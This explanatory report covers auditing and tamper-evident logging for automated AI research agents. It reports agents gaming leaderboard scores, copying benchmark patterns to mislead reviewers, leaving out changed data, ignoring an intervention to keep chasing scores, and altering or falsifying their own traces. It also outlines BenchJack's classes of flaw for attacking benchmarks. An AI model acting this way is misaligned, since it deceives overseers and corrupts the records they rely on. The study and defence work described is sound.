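5. The harness reads the AUC from the output and compares it with the best so far. It keeps the change if the AUC is higher and discards it otherwise.
6. The harness adds one record to the ledger, deletes the marker file and opens the next trial.

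If the machine crashes during training, the marker file is still on the disk at the next start, and the harness will not continue until someone has added a failure record for the interrupted trial.

Each record contains the text of the proposal, the score, the decision, the locations of the changed code and raw output, and, for a failed trial, the type of failure. It also includes a fingerprint of the editable files as they were just before the run. These fingerprints revealed the faulty resets in the study. Fifteen series of 15 trials were supposed to begin with the same training script, but some began with a script that an earlier series had altered. Wong reran all 15 series, and their first records now share one fingerprint.

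The rule in step 5 is simple and leaves nothing to the agent's judgement, but it counts any increase, however small, as an improvement. Some changes will therefore be marked as kept only because of a lucky run.

### What 1,445 trials left behind

The six tasks range from a small synthetic problem to training a language model. Over 1,445 trials, the harness discarded 662 changes that ran properly but brought no improvement. Another 547 trials failed: 242 crashed, 220 were proposals that the harness found impossible or without effect, and 85 had invalid settings. The harness kept the remaining 236 changes, so someone who saw only the improvements would miss about five in six trials.

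These three types account for all the failures, so the check in step 3 never rejected an edit to a protected file in the main trials. Wong tested the check with one deliberate violation, and it worked. This is weak evidence for the first requirement. In several tasks the language model could only choose a setting and a new value, so it had little opportunity to edit anything else.

The most striking failure occurred in the language-model task, which Wong adapted from Karpathy's autoresearch. The task ran in two versions, with and without a summary of earlier trials for the proposing model. Without the summary, all 120 trials failed. With it, three series of 30 trials found improvements and a fourth failed completely. Wong does not conclude from this that agents need a memory of their earlier attempts, because the fingerprints don't confirm that all the series started from the same files and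 a fault in the infrastructure could have caused the failures. The ledger made the failure visible and gave a good reason for this caution, but it didn't contain enough information to explain the failure.

To test what is lost when a log omits failed trials, Wong ran two tasks with a loop that recorded a trial only if it produced a valid score. In the language-model task, all 30 trials failed, so the log was empty, as if no trials had been run. In the other task, which predicts how customers respond to a bank's marketing, the log omitted 13 of 20 trials. In total, 43 of 50 trials went unrecorded. In a matching set of runs, the full ledger recorded all 50.

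The figure of 43 follows from the design. The loop dropped every failed trial, so the share of trials it lost equals its failure rate, and Wong picked the two tasks to cover different failure rates. The main study's failure rate of 38% is a better guide to what such a loop would usually lose. Even that is a large loss for a reader who wants to know how hard the agent had to search.

### Complete provenance by construction

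The study also reports complete provenance for every trial, meaning a chain of five identifiers for the proposal, code change, run, score and decision. Wong states that this completeness follows from how the harness works, so it is not an experimental finding.

The 100% result is also weaker than it sounds, because it would have been the same whatever happened in the runs. The harness computes all five identifiers from the trial's identifier, so a trial that crashed before producing a score still has an identifier for its score. The share of records that point to an actual code change and an actual output file is more informative. That share is lower for failed trials, often for good reasons, since a proposal that the harness rejects at once never produces output. The public release contains the ledgers but not the code changes or output files, so outsiders can recompute the totals but can't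 examine the code behind a particular score.

Even the rule of one record per trial had an exception. After a crash in the language-model task, one ledger had no record for the first trial and two for the second. One irregular case in 1,445 hardly affects the results, but it occurred during crash recovery, which the marker file was meant to handle. Auditors therefore still need to check the design's guarantees against the ledger.

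A bigger gap appeared after the faulty resets, when the scripts that restarted the 15 series deleted the old ledgers and the new series reused the old names. Wong reports this, but someone who had only the released ledgers would find 15 clean series and no sign of the earlier ones. The harness could only append to the ledger, but other programs on the same machine could delete it. Detecting such a deletion takes further measures, such as hash chains and copies held by an outside party.

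A ledger can also be complete and misleading. In one set of runs outside the 1,445, the training program took the batch size and several other settings from its environment and ignored the values in the script. The language model kept proposing new batch sizes. The records list these as valid trials with no improvement, so a reader would conclude that the batch size doesn't matter for this classifier, although no trial had varied it. Noticing the mistake requires comparing the proposed setting with the one the training program used, so the ledger should record both.

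### Descriptions frozen before the result

A ledger records what the agent ran, but the agent can still change its explanation of why it ran it. Suppose an agent changes the loss function and the training data together, and the score goes up. It can then claim it was testing whichever change makes the better story.

Chen and colleagues prevent this by requiring their agents to write a short paper before training. Each paper has an abstract, a motivation, at least five references, the training objective, the data, the settings and a declaration about outside models and benchmark data. The harness freezes the text under a permanent identifier before anyone knows the score, and later publishes it unchanged with the result. In one example, an agent proposes to make a model less sycophantic by training it to prefer answers that maintain a position when a user objects. The agent expects the effect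 to carry over to questions outside the training data. If the method fails there, the agent can't claim afterwards that it had a different aim.

The papers are also useful as data, because they all have the same form. Chen and colleagues had 1,601, far too many for people to check by rerunning the methods. They sorted the papers and found that 98% of the sycophancy methods shared a basic approach and that 74% of all methods trained a model partly on its own output. More complex methods also tended to score higher, but mostly because both complexity and scores rose during a run. Among methods from the same stage of a run, the relationship weakened or reversed. Without a record of the order in which the methods were produced, complexity would have looked like a cause of higher scores.

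These descriptions commit the agent to less than the registrations in Kanke's rTaste study, which also specified a statistic, a threshold and a probability of passing it. An agent that writes only "we expect this to transfer" can count almost any positive result as a success. Freezing the descriptions also doesn't prevent selection, because an agent with 150 frozen descriptions still has 150 chances of a lucky score, so the practice only works together with a complete list of attempts.

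### Measuring whether a record is sufficient

Two evaluations can report the same result although one kept every command and the other kept only "passed". Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, proposes to measure how much of an agent's decision someone could reconstruct from the record. The metric covers eight kinds of evidence:

- what the agent did
- what it had permission to do
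- what the monitor could see
- which rules and conditions applied at the time
- which agent, step or person was responsible
- whether someone could replay the decision under changed conditions
- whether the evidence is enough to decide the claim in question
- whether there were signs that the agent knew it was in a test

For each kind there is a fixed list of required elements, and the score is

*r* = elements present in the record / elements required

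A claim then gets the lowest *r* among the kinds of evidence it depends on. Singh and colleagues apply the same weakest-link rule to sandboxes.

Suppose a lab claims its harness blocked an edit to the file that splits the data. Evidence about permission requires four elements: the action requested, the verdict, the rule behind the verdict and the authority the agent was acting on. If the log contains only the request and the verdict, *r* for permission is 0.5. Even if the record of the action itself is complete, with an *r* of 1, the claim as a whole gets 0.5, because the log doesn't record why the harness refused the edit.

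The program Solozobov released is simpler than this. It checks twelve fields and computes something close to an average. On four existing inputs, the scores ranged from 0.458 to 0.833, or 5.5 to 10 fields out of 12 if a partly filled field counts half. In a constructed example, the program blocked a bare record that scored 0.542 and passed a more detailed one that scored 0.667. The difference is one and a half fields, and the record that passed was still a third short of a full score.

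None of the scored traces met the conditions for a replay, which include the exact model version, the model's full input, the random seed or sampling settings, and a way to recreate the environment. Without these, nobody can go back to a decision, change one thing and see whether the agent would have acted differently. Four inputs are too few to say how common this problem is, and their sources included only one established evaluation harness. The problem still seems likely to be common, because few projects record all of this unless they plan for a replay from the start.

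The metric checks whether evidence is present, but not whether it is true, so a forged log could get a perfect score. So could a log whose fields look complete but mean little, such as the score identifier of a crashed run. The metric works best as a checklist before an experiment, when a lab can still add missing fields.

### Two systems that write their own papers

A good record is of little use if readers overlook what is in it, and Wong did not test whether a ledger helps people find mistakes. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested how much a reader gains from logs and code, but with a language model as the reader.

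The researchers first needed research with known flaws, so they studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a project from an idea to a finished paper. They invented a problem so that neither system could have seen it before. In this problem, a hidden rule determines whether to accept a sequence of coloured shapes. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. Because the researchers controlled the rule and the data, they could set a separate test for each of four pitfalls.

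**Choosing convenient benchmarks.** The systems had to pick four of 20 datasets. The names gave no hint of difficulty, but each dataset came with the best earlier score. When Agent Laboratory made a choice, it took the first four on the list 82% of the time, whatever order the datasets were in. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy datasets when it had the earlier scores. It made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels with the scores, compared with 18% without them.

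**Leaking test data.** The researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. Even a method that has learned the rule perfectly can then score only 80% or 70%, so a higher score suggests that the system has used the test labels. They found no such leak in 20 runs of each system. But two of Agent Laboratory's runs and five of The AI Scientist v2's used only part of the data or invented new data, and three of those five reported 100% accuracy. Neither of Agent Laboratory's two papers mentioned the change, and nor did some of The AI Scientist v2's. In one case, Agent Laboratory's log recorded the reason, which was that the substitute data would make training faster.

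**Misusing metrics.** The systems received two equally valid measures of accuracy. One gives more weight to sequences with many different shapes:

shape-weighted accuracy = sum of *C* over the correct cases / sum of *C* over all cases

where *C* is the number of different shapes in a sequence. The other does the same with colours. By corrupting some test labels, the researchers made one measure come out lower than the other, which gave the systems a reason to report only the better one. Neither system did this consistently. When the shape measure came first in the instructions, Agent Laboratory reported only that one in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the worse of the two. When the colour measure came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of its 40 runs and used other measures instead. This looks more like carelessness than an attempt to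 flatter the results, but a reader of the paper can't tell the difference.

**Selecting after the fact.** Both systems have a component that compares finished experiments and picks one to develop or report. The researchers gave each component five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the test scores and left the others unchanged. A component that ignored the test scores would have made the same choices as before. After the reversal, Agent Laboratory picked the experiment with the best training and validation scores in 43.5% of trials, down from 78.5%. The AI Scientist v2 did so in 31.5%, down from 82%. In 49% of trials, it picked the experiment with the worst validation score and the best test score, which it had never picked before the reversal.

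This last result is the most serious, because the flaw is built into both systems and affects every paper they write. It is also the easiest to fix, because the component can't select on test scores if the harness withholds them until the choice is final.

### With and without the logs

Luo and colleagues then collected 200 projects for each pitfall, half of them with the flaw. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, to judge whether each project had the flaw, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

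| Pitfall | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenient benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Misused metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

When the model saw only the paper, it did no better than guessing at which projects were flawed. This makes sense, since a paper that reports one experiment looks the same whether or not its authors discarded four others. With the logs and code, the model found 78% of the flawed projects instead of 47% and raised fewer false alarms. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for research by AI systems, and the evidence supports this.

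The exact figures are less certain. The comparison adds the logs and the code together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Leaks and misused metrics were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted some by hand and altered the logs to match. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and the largest improvement was for leaks. The researchers also told the model which pitfall to look for and gave it rules for recognising it. An auditor who isn't told what to look for would probably do worse, though a newer model might do better.

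Even under these conditions, the model missed a third of the projects with selection after the fact. It also wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects, so when flaws are rare, most of the projects it flags will be sound. A simple program with a complete ledger might detect such selection better, because it could count the attempts and check which ones the paper mentions.

### The scan for cheating

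Chen and colleagues searched the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating. A monitor read every trace, including the agent's reasoning, in pieces because the traces were too long to read at once. Claude Opus 4.8 then read each suspicious trace in full and confirmed cheating in 39 methods, or 2.4% of the total. In most of these cases, the agent had rerun the same model. In the others, it had copied a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the reviewer.

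The types leave different evidence. A program can find many reruns without reading any reasoning, by looking for attempts that are nearly identical. Wong's harness does something similar to identify proposals that repeat a failed idea. It compares the words in two summaries:

similarity = words that appear in both / words that appear in either

"Increase learning rate to 0.002" and "increase learning rate to 0.003" share four of their six distinct words, a similarity of 0.67. The harness treats a score of 0.6 or higher as a near-duplicate. An agent could avoid a match by rewording its proposals, so comparing the code as well would be safer.

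Attempts to mislead a reviewer are much harder to find this way, because the code and the description can both look innocent. The evidence was in the agents' own reasoning. One agent planned to copy a pattern from a sycophancy benchmark and wrote that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern". A log of only the code and the scores would have lost this evidence. Projects should therefore keep the reasoning where they can, although an agent may not write down its real motives.

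The 2.4% is a minimum, because nobody knows how many cases the scan missed. If the scan found half of all the cases, the true number would be 78, or about 5% of the methods, and if it found one in ten, the number would be 390, or about 24%. Planting known cases among the traces would give an estimate of the share it finds, but Chen and colleagues report no such test.

The agents ran on Claude, the same model that confirmed the cases. If Claude treats a shortcut as legitimate, the agents are more likely to take it and the reviewer is more likely to accept it. A second reviewer model from another company would help, since it is less likely to make the same mistakes. The result for the published methods is more reliable than the overall rate because those methods also had to pass a hidden benchmark and an audit.

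### Runs that looked better or worse than they were

The alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, examined three of its own automated research projects. In each run, four to six Claude agents worked for up to about 16 hours and submitted up to a couple of hundred results. Every submission received a score and a place on a leaderboard that all the agents could see. The team calls the scoring data held out, but the agents saw the scores, so in practice these were hill-climbing scores.

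The team found the logs hard to judge and came to rely on what it calls check-ins. It copies an agent's conversation mid-run and asks the copy what it is trying to achieve. A judge model then rates the answer and the agent's behaviour from 0, if the agent is optimizing only for the measurement, to 100, if it is pursuing the researcher's actual goal.

In the first project, the agents had to teach a model sets of linked concepts, such as a colour, an animal and a shape, so that it could fill in a missing one. The score rose steadily and the researcher in charge thought all the agents had stayed focused, but the check-ins showed that one had abandoned its own experiment to copy a competitor. Another had stopped using the public test and was optimising directly for the leaderboard. A third had decided that the score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical versions in a row.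 This did not spoil the overall result, but it shows that an experienced researcher can see a rising score, look quickly at the logs, and miss that some of the work is worthless.

In the second project, the agents had to make a backdoor survive later training. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only in response to a certain trigger. The agents reached the maximum score almost immediately, so the leaderboard could no longer guide them. They then devised harder tests of their own and eventually found a method that worked. The team considers this by far its most successful run and suspects that the agents did better work because they had no score left to chase. A second run went much the same way, which makes an accident less likely. But both runs had the same task, so it is hard to tell whether the lack of a usable score or the subject made the difference without trying another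 task that also has no usable score.

As the run went on, the agents in this project also described their work in increasingly private language, and the titles of late submissions mean almost nothing to an outsider. A complete log of these titles meets every formal requirement but doesn't tell an auditor what the agents did. The description that Chen and colleagues require before training would help, because a monitor rejects it if it omits anything a reader needs to reproduce the method.

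In the third project, the agents had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions are spreading among AI safety researchers. A language model graded the post. After about 150 submissions, the text had hardly changed, because the agents had worked out that the grades were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text until it got a higher grade. The team intervened and asked for proper research, but the agents prioritised the original instruction to maximise the score. The same problem occurred in a repeat with another Claude model and no intervention.

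The researchers dismissed the repeat as a complete failure, but this time the check-ins revealed good work they had missed. One agent, after restarting without its earlier conversation, stopped resubmitting and began collecting data from an online forum. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it went back to trying to raise its score. So the researchers had overlooked bad work in a run they thought successful and good work in one they thought had failed. People who ask an AI system to search the logs for what they expect will probably make both mistakes.

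Check-ins take little effort and are evidently useful, but they rely on the agent's own account of its behaviour, and the question can influence the answer. An agent asked whether it would behave differently without competition may infer that the researcher disapproves of score-chasing. The submissions are stronger evidence, because ten near-identical entries are visible whatever the agent says about them. A sensible procedure is to use check-ins to find suspicious stretches of a run and then examine what the agent submitted during them.

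In most of these cases, the agents were open about what they were doing, in their reasoning or when asked. An agent that wanted to mislead people would have every reason to keep quiet and make its work look ordinary. In November 2026, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues) reported that human auditors with full research transcripts mostly failed to distinguish sabotaged research from honest work.

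## Making changes to the log detectable

An audit is only as reliable as the log it uses. In Wong's study, a restart script accidentally deleted old ledgers and left no record of the deletion. In a 2026 preprint, Jeremy Qin, David Schmotz and colleagues found that most of the agents they tested altered their own traces in at least one test.

How often this happens seems to depend on the setting. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 an editable transcript of its own session, and the model changed nothing in 40 runs. This is weak evidence of restraint, because the model never looked at the file. By contrast, investigators of the Hugging Face incident estimated that over 7% of their transcripts contained deliberately falsified tool calls (quoted in *Benchmark Contamination*, 2026).

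A log can go wrong in four ways:

- Someone alters an entry, for instance to hide which file the agent changed.
- Someone deletes an entry from the middle, such as a failed trial.
- Someone cuts entries off the end, such as ten reruns that failed to reproduce the best score.
- Nobody writes the entry in the first place.

Cryptography can expose alterations, deletions and cuts. It can't help with an entry that nobody wrote, because there is nothing to check.

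### A chain of hashes

A cryptographic hash is a fingerprint of a file, and can tie an approval to the exact code. The widely used hash function SHA-256 produces a 32-byte hash for a file of any length. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is entry number *i*, H is the hash function and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. The fifth hash therefore depends on all five entries and on their order.

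Suppose the ledger for the overnight classifier has five entries. According to entry 3, the agent split the data differently and the AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.83. Someone later edits this entry so that the gain appears to come from a new learning rate. A verifier then recomputes each hash from the entry and the stored hash before it, and compares the result with the stored value. The outcome depends on how thorough the forger was:

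| Check | Only entry 3 changed | Entry 3 and its hash changed | Entry 3 changed, hashes 3 to 5 rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries 1 and 2 | Match | Match | Match |
| Entry 3 | Mismatch | Match | Match |
| Entry 4 | Match | Mismatch | Match |
| Entry 5 | Match | Match | Match |
| Latest hash against a copy held elsewhere | Match | Match | Mismatch |

Deleting entry 3 also causes a mismatch at entry 4, whose hash depends on entry 3. But if someone deletes entries 4 and 5, the first three still match, so the chain alone doesn't reveal the deletion.

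*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that controls what agents may do and keeps its log in such a chain. Each row also has a sequence number, and the verifier reports whether the first break is a gap in the numbering or a changed row. The hashes cover digests of the content rather than the content itself, so the chain still verifies after the operator erases confidential data. This is useful when, for example, a lab studying medical records has to delete data but still wants to prove how many trials it ran.

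### Giving the latest hash to someone else

As the last column of the table shows, anyone who can write to the file can also recompute every hash in the chain after a change, because SHA-256 uses no secret key. For a ledger of 1,445 records like Wong's, this takes a fraction of a second. If the lab itself is under suspicion, a chain that only the lab holds doesn't prove that the log is unaltered. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about append-only logs, which don't by themselves "remove the operator from the trust model".

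The lab therefore has to give the latest hash to someone it doesn't control, such as a journal, a funder or a public timestamping service that signs the hash together with the time. The recipient stores 32 bytes and can't read the experiments from them. If the lab later alters or removes any entry that the hash covers, it can no longer produce a chain that ends in that hash.

The lab can change a log entry undetected until a hash covering that entry has left the lab. If it runs a trial every five minutes and sends one hash an hour, it can rewrite up to twelve entries. Sending a hash after every trial reduces this to one, and the hashes for 1,445 trials total only 46 kilobytes.

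The recipient also needs to know how many ledgers there are. A lab could keep five ledgers, send out hashes for all of them and publish only the one with the best result. That ledger would pass verification. To prevent this, the lab can register each series of trials with the recipient before it starts. In Wong's study, registration would have exposed the deletion, because the recipient would have held hashes that matched no released ledger.

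*NovaFabric* (2026) credits linked hashes to Haber and Stornetta, who proposed them in 1991 for time-stamping documents. It also describes later work by Schneier and Kelsey that protects a log on a machine an intruder may take over. Their method prevents the intruder from secretly altering entries made before the break-in. It can't ensure that later entries are true, since the intruder then controls the program that writes them.

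### Merkle trees

To check one entry against the latest hash of a chain, a verifier has to work through all the entries after it. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. The operator of the log hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until one value, the root, is left. Eight entries give eight hashes at the bottom, then four, then two, then the root.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. For entry 3 of eight, the operator provides the entry and three hashes, and the verifier uses them as follows:

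1. Hash entry 3 and combine the result with the hash of entry 4. This gives the hash for entries 3 and 4.
2. Combine that with the hash for entries 1 and 2, which gives the hash for entries 1 to 4.
3. Combine that with the hash for entries 5 to 8, and compare the result with the root.

The proof needs at most one hash for each level of the tree below the root. A ledger of 1,445 records has 11 such levels, because 1,445 is between 2¹⁰ (1,024) and 2¹¹ (2,048), so the proof takes at most 11 hashes, or 352 bytes with SHA-256. Doubling the ledger adds one hash to that maximum. *Right to History* (2026) cites a proof size of 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events.

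A consistency proof shows that an older log is a prefix of the newer one, so the operator has only added entries. Suppose a reviewer saved the root when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The operator sends the hash for entries 5 to 8, and the reviewer combines it with the old root. If the result equals the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. Proofs for other log lengths may take a few more hashes.

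For a ledger of 1,445 short records, a chain is enough because a reviewer can download the whole file and check it. A tree is worth the extra work if a lab wants to prove that one record is in the log without showing the others, or if the log contains every command from thousands of agents.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, designed such a tree for logs with an untrusted operator. Their system could add more than 1,750 events a second, so it would have logged all of Wong's trials in under a second. Auditors must regularly ask the operator for both kinds of proof, because otherwise the operator can change past entries without being caught.

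The best-known public use is Certificate Transparency. Browsers use certificates to recognise genuine websites, so a wrongly issued certificate can help an impostor. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, RFC 9162, 2021) specifies public Merkle logs of website certificates. Anyone can act as a monitor by copying the logs and looking for suspicious certificates. When a log accepts a certificate, it issues a signed timestamp, and anyone who has seen this timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof. Failure to provide one is evidence of misconduct by the log.

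An operator could still show different people different, internally consistent versions of a log. Witnesses make this harder. A witness is an outside party that signs a new root only after checking that the log extends the version it signed before. If readers accept only roots signed by several witnesses, the operator can't easily maintain a second version. A few universities or journals could do this for one another's research ledgers at very little cost.

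### Tying a score to code, data and model

A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute and that anyone can check with the matching public key. With signatures and hashes, a lab can tie a score to the files that produced it. For the classifier, the signed record of a trial could contain:

- hashes of the training script, the data files, the rule that splits the data and the scorer
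- a hash of the software environment, and the random seed
- a hash of the trained classifier
- the name and version of the model behind the agent
- the AUC and the hash of the previous record

Anyone who receives the files can check their hashes against the record and then recompute the AUC. If the lab later substitutes a tidier script or an easier test set, the hashes won't match.

The signature only shows that the key's holder vouches for the record. The harness therefore has to keep the key away from the agent and, as with approved code, run exactly the files it hashed. A lab can also hash the agent's model if it trained that model itself, but if the agent runs on a company's servers, outsiders have to trust the version name the company reports.

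Ghosh's test system for coding agents implements much of this. A program outside the sandbox signs every tool call, and the signed verdict on each run contains hashes of the evidence. To check a verdict, a program verifies the signatures, compares every call and evidence file with its hash, reapplies the fixed rules and compares the result with the original verdict. In one of the studies, all 1,275 verdicts matched.

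Ghosh also staged an attack with a scripted agent. Rewriting the agent's own transcript hid two tool calls from a simple automated judge, but the signed record still contained them. When Ghosh removed records from the signed bundle and adjusted its list of hashes to match, verification failed. But the bundle doesn't prove that the agent had no access to the signing key, so outsiders have to take Ghosh's word that it didn't.

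A signed record still has to be interpreted. In one of Ghosh's studies, a language model recognised all 55 cases of cheating, while fixed rules applied to the record found only 27. But across the studies, the record showed that three runs had changed a test file and then restored it, which nobody could have seen from the final files. Ghosh concludes that the model should do the judging, with the signed record as its evidence, which seems right.

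Telling an agent that it is being recorded may also discourage cheating. When Ghosh added the sentence "This session is recorded" to the instructions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 6 of 60 impossible tasks instead of 22. An explicit ban on the usual form of cheating, with no mention of recording, reduced the number to 1. The sentence about recording may therefore have worked mainly as a reminder to behave properly.

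Other systems combine the same components differently. *NovaFabric* puts a complete agent session in a signed envelope and adds a trusted timestamp and a Merkle log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) groups events into Merkle trees and records their roots on a blockchain, and is designed to take less than a millisecond per event. A blockchain is one way to keep hashes outside the lab's control, but a timestamping service or a few witnesses would be simpler for a single lab.

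### Who writes each entry

A hash chain can verify even when the log's entries are false. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a harness falsify its own record in 28 runs. It left out a model reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in the other 14. The harness also computed a hash chain over the record, and the chain verified in all 28 cases because it could only detect changes made after the harness had written the record.

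Harnesses also lose information by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, rejects some model replies, such as those that request several tool calls at once, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In a study, this happened in 19 of 28 unmodified runs with one model, and every record looked complete. None of the 16 agent frameworks examined in the same study keeps a record that outsiders can check without trusting the framework.

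It therefore matters where in the system an entry originates:

| Record | Who writes it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript inside the sandbox | The agent's own software | The agent may be able to edit it |
| Harness log | The harness | It may omit or misreport events |
| Log of model traffic | A separate program between the harness and the model | It doesn't show what happened on the machine |
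| Log of processes and files | A monitor outside the harness | It may show that a program failed, but not what it printed |
| Copy of the model calls | The company that runs the model | The company has to keep it and share it |

Dai and colleagues combined the logs of model traffic and of processes and files into a second ledger. A separate program writes the ledger, links its rows in a hash chain and has a public service timestamp the latest row. An auditor then compares the ledger with the harness's record. Anything found only in the ledger was omitted from the record, and anything found only in the record was fabricated or rewritten.

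The main test used 84 runs, with all the rules fixed beforehand. The comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on the unaltered records, although it found real omissions in 15 of them. In an earlier test it found 109 of 115 alterations, but this is weaker evidence because the comparison wrongly flagged 37 of 115 clean records until the researchers added exceptions for harmless differences.

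Careful reading was an unreliable way to detect changes. The model with the fewest false alarms detected 49% of altered records, and groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, detected 37%.

The comparison also has to work against an attacker who knows its rules. A model with access to the rules wrote 100 fabrications in two rounds of 50. The original version of the comparison caught 65 but missed the 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record. The researchers repaired a stricter version with a one-line change after the first round, and it caught all 50 fabrications in the second. This is encouraging, but the repair fixed a weakness they had just seen, and a different attacker might find another.

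The second ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, mainly because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the researchers kept every version. They estimate that 1.08 times would be enough. The mechanism needs about 230 lines of code, plus a short set of rules for each record format. The extra storage seems manageable for most research projects, whose saved models usually take up far more space than text logs.

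The researchers also guarded against an operator who rewrites the second ledger. They retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls made in the main test, and every one was identical to the ledger's copy.

In a sensible setup for an overnight search, the harness writes one record per trial and the scorer keeps its own list of everything it scored. Both logs should be on a machine that the agent can't access, and an outside party should receive each log's latest hash after every trial.

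### Runs that never reach the log

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that signatures, hash chains and outside copies of hashes can't establish that a log is complete. Applied to research, the argument is as follows:

1. In one possible history, a lab ran 100 trials and logged all of them. In another, it ran 300 and logged the same 100.
2. The ledger, its signatures and the hashes held elsewhere are identical in both histories.
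3. An auditor who sees only these records must reach the same verdict in both cases.
4. The claim that every trial is in the ledger is true in one history and false in the other, so the auditor can't safely confirm or reject it.

No better hash function would change this. *Agent Flight Recorder* accordingly lists completeness as something it does not try to guarantee.

To distinguish the two histories, an auditor needs a record that the lab doesn't write and that the missing trials would have affected. For example, 100 trials of five minutes each use about 8 hours of computing time, and 300 use 25. If the log shows 100 trials but an outside company charged the lab for 25 hours, the lab has to explain the other 17. Some of that time may have gone into testing the code or preparing the data, so the bill is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the lab hid trials.

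False entries are just as hard to detect from the log alone. In a further experiment by Dai and colleagues, a program changed failing test results to passing ones before they reached the model or the harness. The log of model traffic therefore contained the same false results as the harness's record. The separate log of processes revealed the changes in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide, because it recorded how each test program ended. It would not have revealed a false AUC from a program that ended normally, which can only be detected by recomputing the score from the original files.

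Zhao also points out that a claim that the ledger is complete is much easier to refute than to support. A single verified trial missing from the ledger disproves it, but confirming it requires evidence about every way a trial could have run. Labs should therefore make narrower claims. For example, if the scoring service keeps an independent list, a lab can show that every result the service scored is in the ledger, but not that nobody tried the same idea on another computer first.

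## Testing the evaluator before trusting it

A complete, unaltered ledger can still contain wrong scores, because the scorer may accept bad work or reject good work. A lab can test an evaluator the way it would test a kitchen scale, by checking it against known values. The scale should show zero when empty and 1 kilogram under a 1-kilogram weight. Similarly, the evaluator should give the correct result on control runs whose outcome the lab knows in advance.

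### Five control runs

For the classifier whose AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.83, the controls could look like this:

| Control | Version for the classifier | Correct outcome | What another outcome would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing agent | Returns the training script unchanged | No gain beyond seed noise | The scorer rewards work that nobody did |
| Known cheat | Trains on the validation labels | The harness blocks it | A hole in the trust boundary |
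| Honest agent | Makes an ordinary improvement | No flag | A monitor that mistakes real work for cheating |
| Correct solution | A script known to reach 0.83 | A score of 0.83 | A faulty scorer or an overly strict check |
| Task with no legitimate solution | All labels shuffled at random | The agent admits failure | A leak, or an agent that cheats when it can't succeed |

A lab needs to test its evaluator on a do-nothing agent, a known cheat, an honest agent and a correct solution. The first two alone wouldn't expose an evaluator that rejects everything, and the last two alone wouldn't expose one that accepts everything.

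With shuffled labels, no classifier can do better than an AUC of 0.5 except by luck. The standard error of such a chance result is

SE = √((*n*₁ + *n*₀ + 1) / (12 × *n*₁ × *n*₀))

where *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of signal and noise cases. With 500 of each, this is 0.018, so the best of 150 independent attempts would average about 0.55. If an agent reports 0.70, it has almost certainly found a leak.

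Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) developed a checklist that separates task validity (only an agent with the relevant ability can solve the task) from outcome validity (a passing score means that the agent solved it). The easiest control to run is an agent that does nothing, and established benchmarks fail it. In *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, ddkang reports that such an agent passes 38% of the tasks in τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools during a conversation. If another agent scores 50% there, including all the tasks that the idle agent passes, it has solved only 19% of the remaining tasks (12 of 62 percentage points). When the right response is to leave everything unchanged, for example because a customer asks for something the rules forbid, the scorer should require the agent to say so, which an idle agent wouldn't do.

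### An automated attacker

A team at the University of California, Berkeley, automated the search for ways to cheat on benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports the first results, from April. The team's program solved no tasks but scored 100% on six of eight agent benchmarks (roughly 100% in one case). On the other two, it scored about 98% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use.

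Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, describe the team's tool, BenchJack, and apply it to ten benchmarks, not including GAIA. BenchJack directs a coding agent through three stages. The agent first maps how the benchmark computes its scores and where an agent's output enters that process. It then looks for eight classes of flaw:

- the agent and the scorer share an environment
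- the answers are within the agent's reach
- the scorer executes something the agent supplied
- a submission can give instructions to a model-based judge
- the scorer matches text too loosely
- the scoring logic skips checks or passes work by default
- the scorer trusts output that the agent could have altered
- the agent has permissions that the task doesn't require

In the third stage, the agent writes and runs an attack that aims for the highest score without doing the tasks. The attack must start the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to a model in a normal run.

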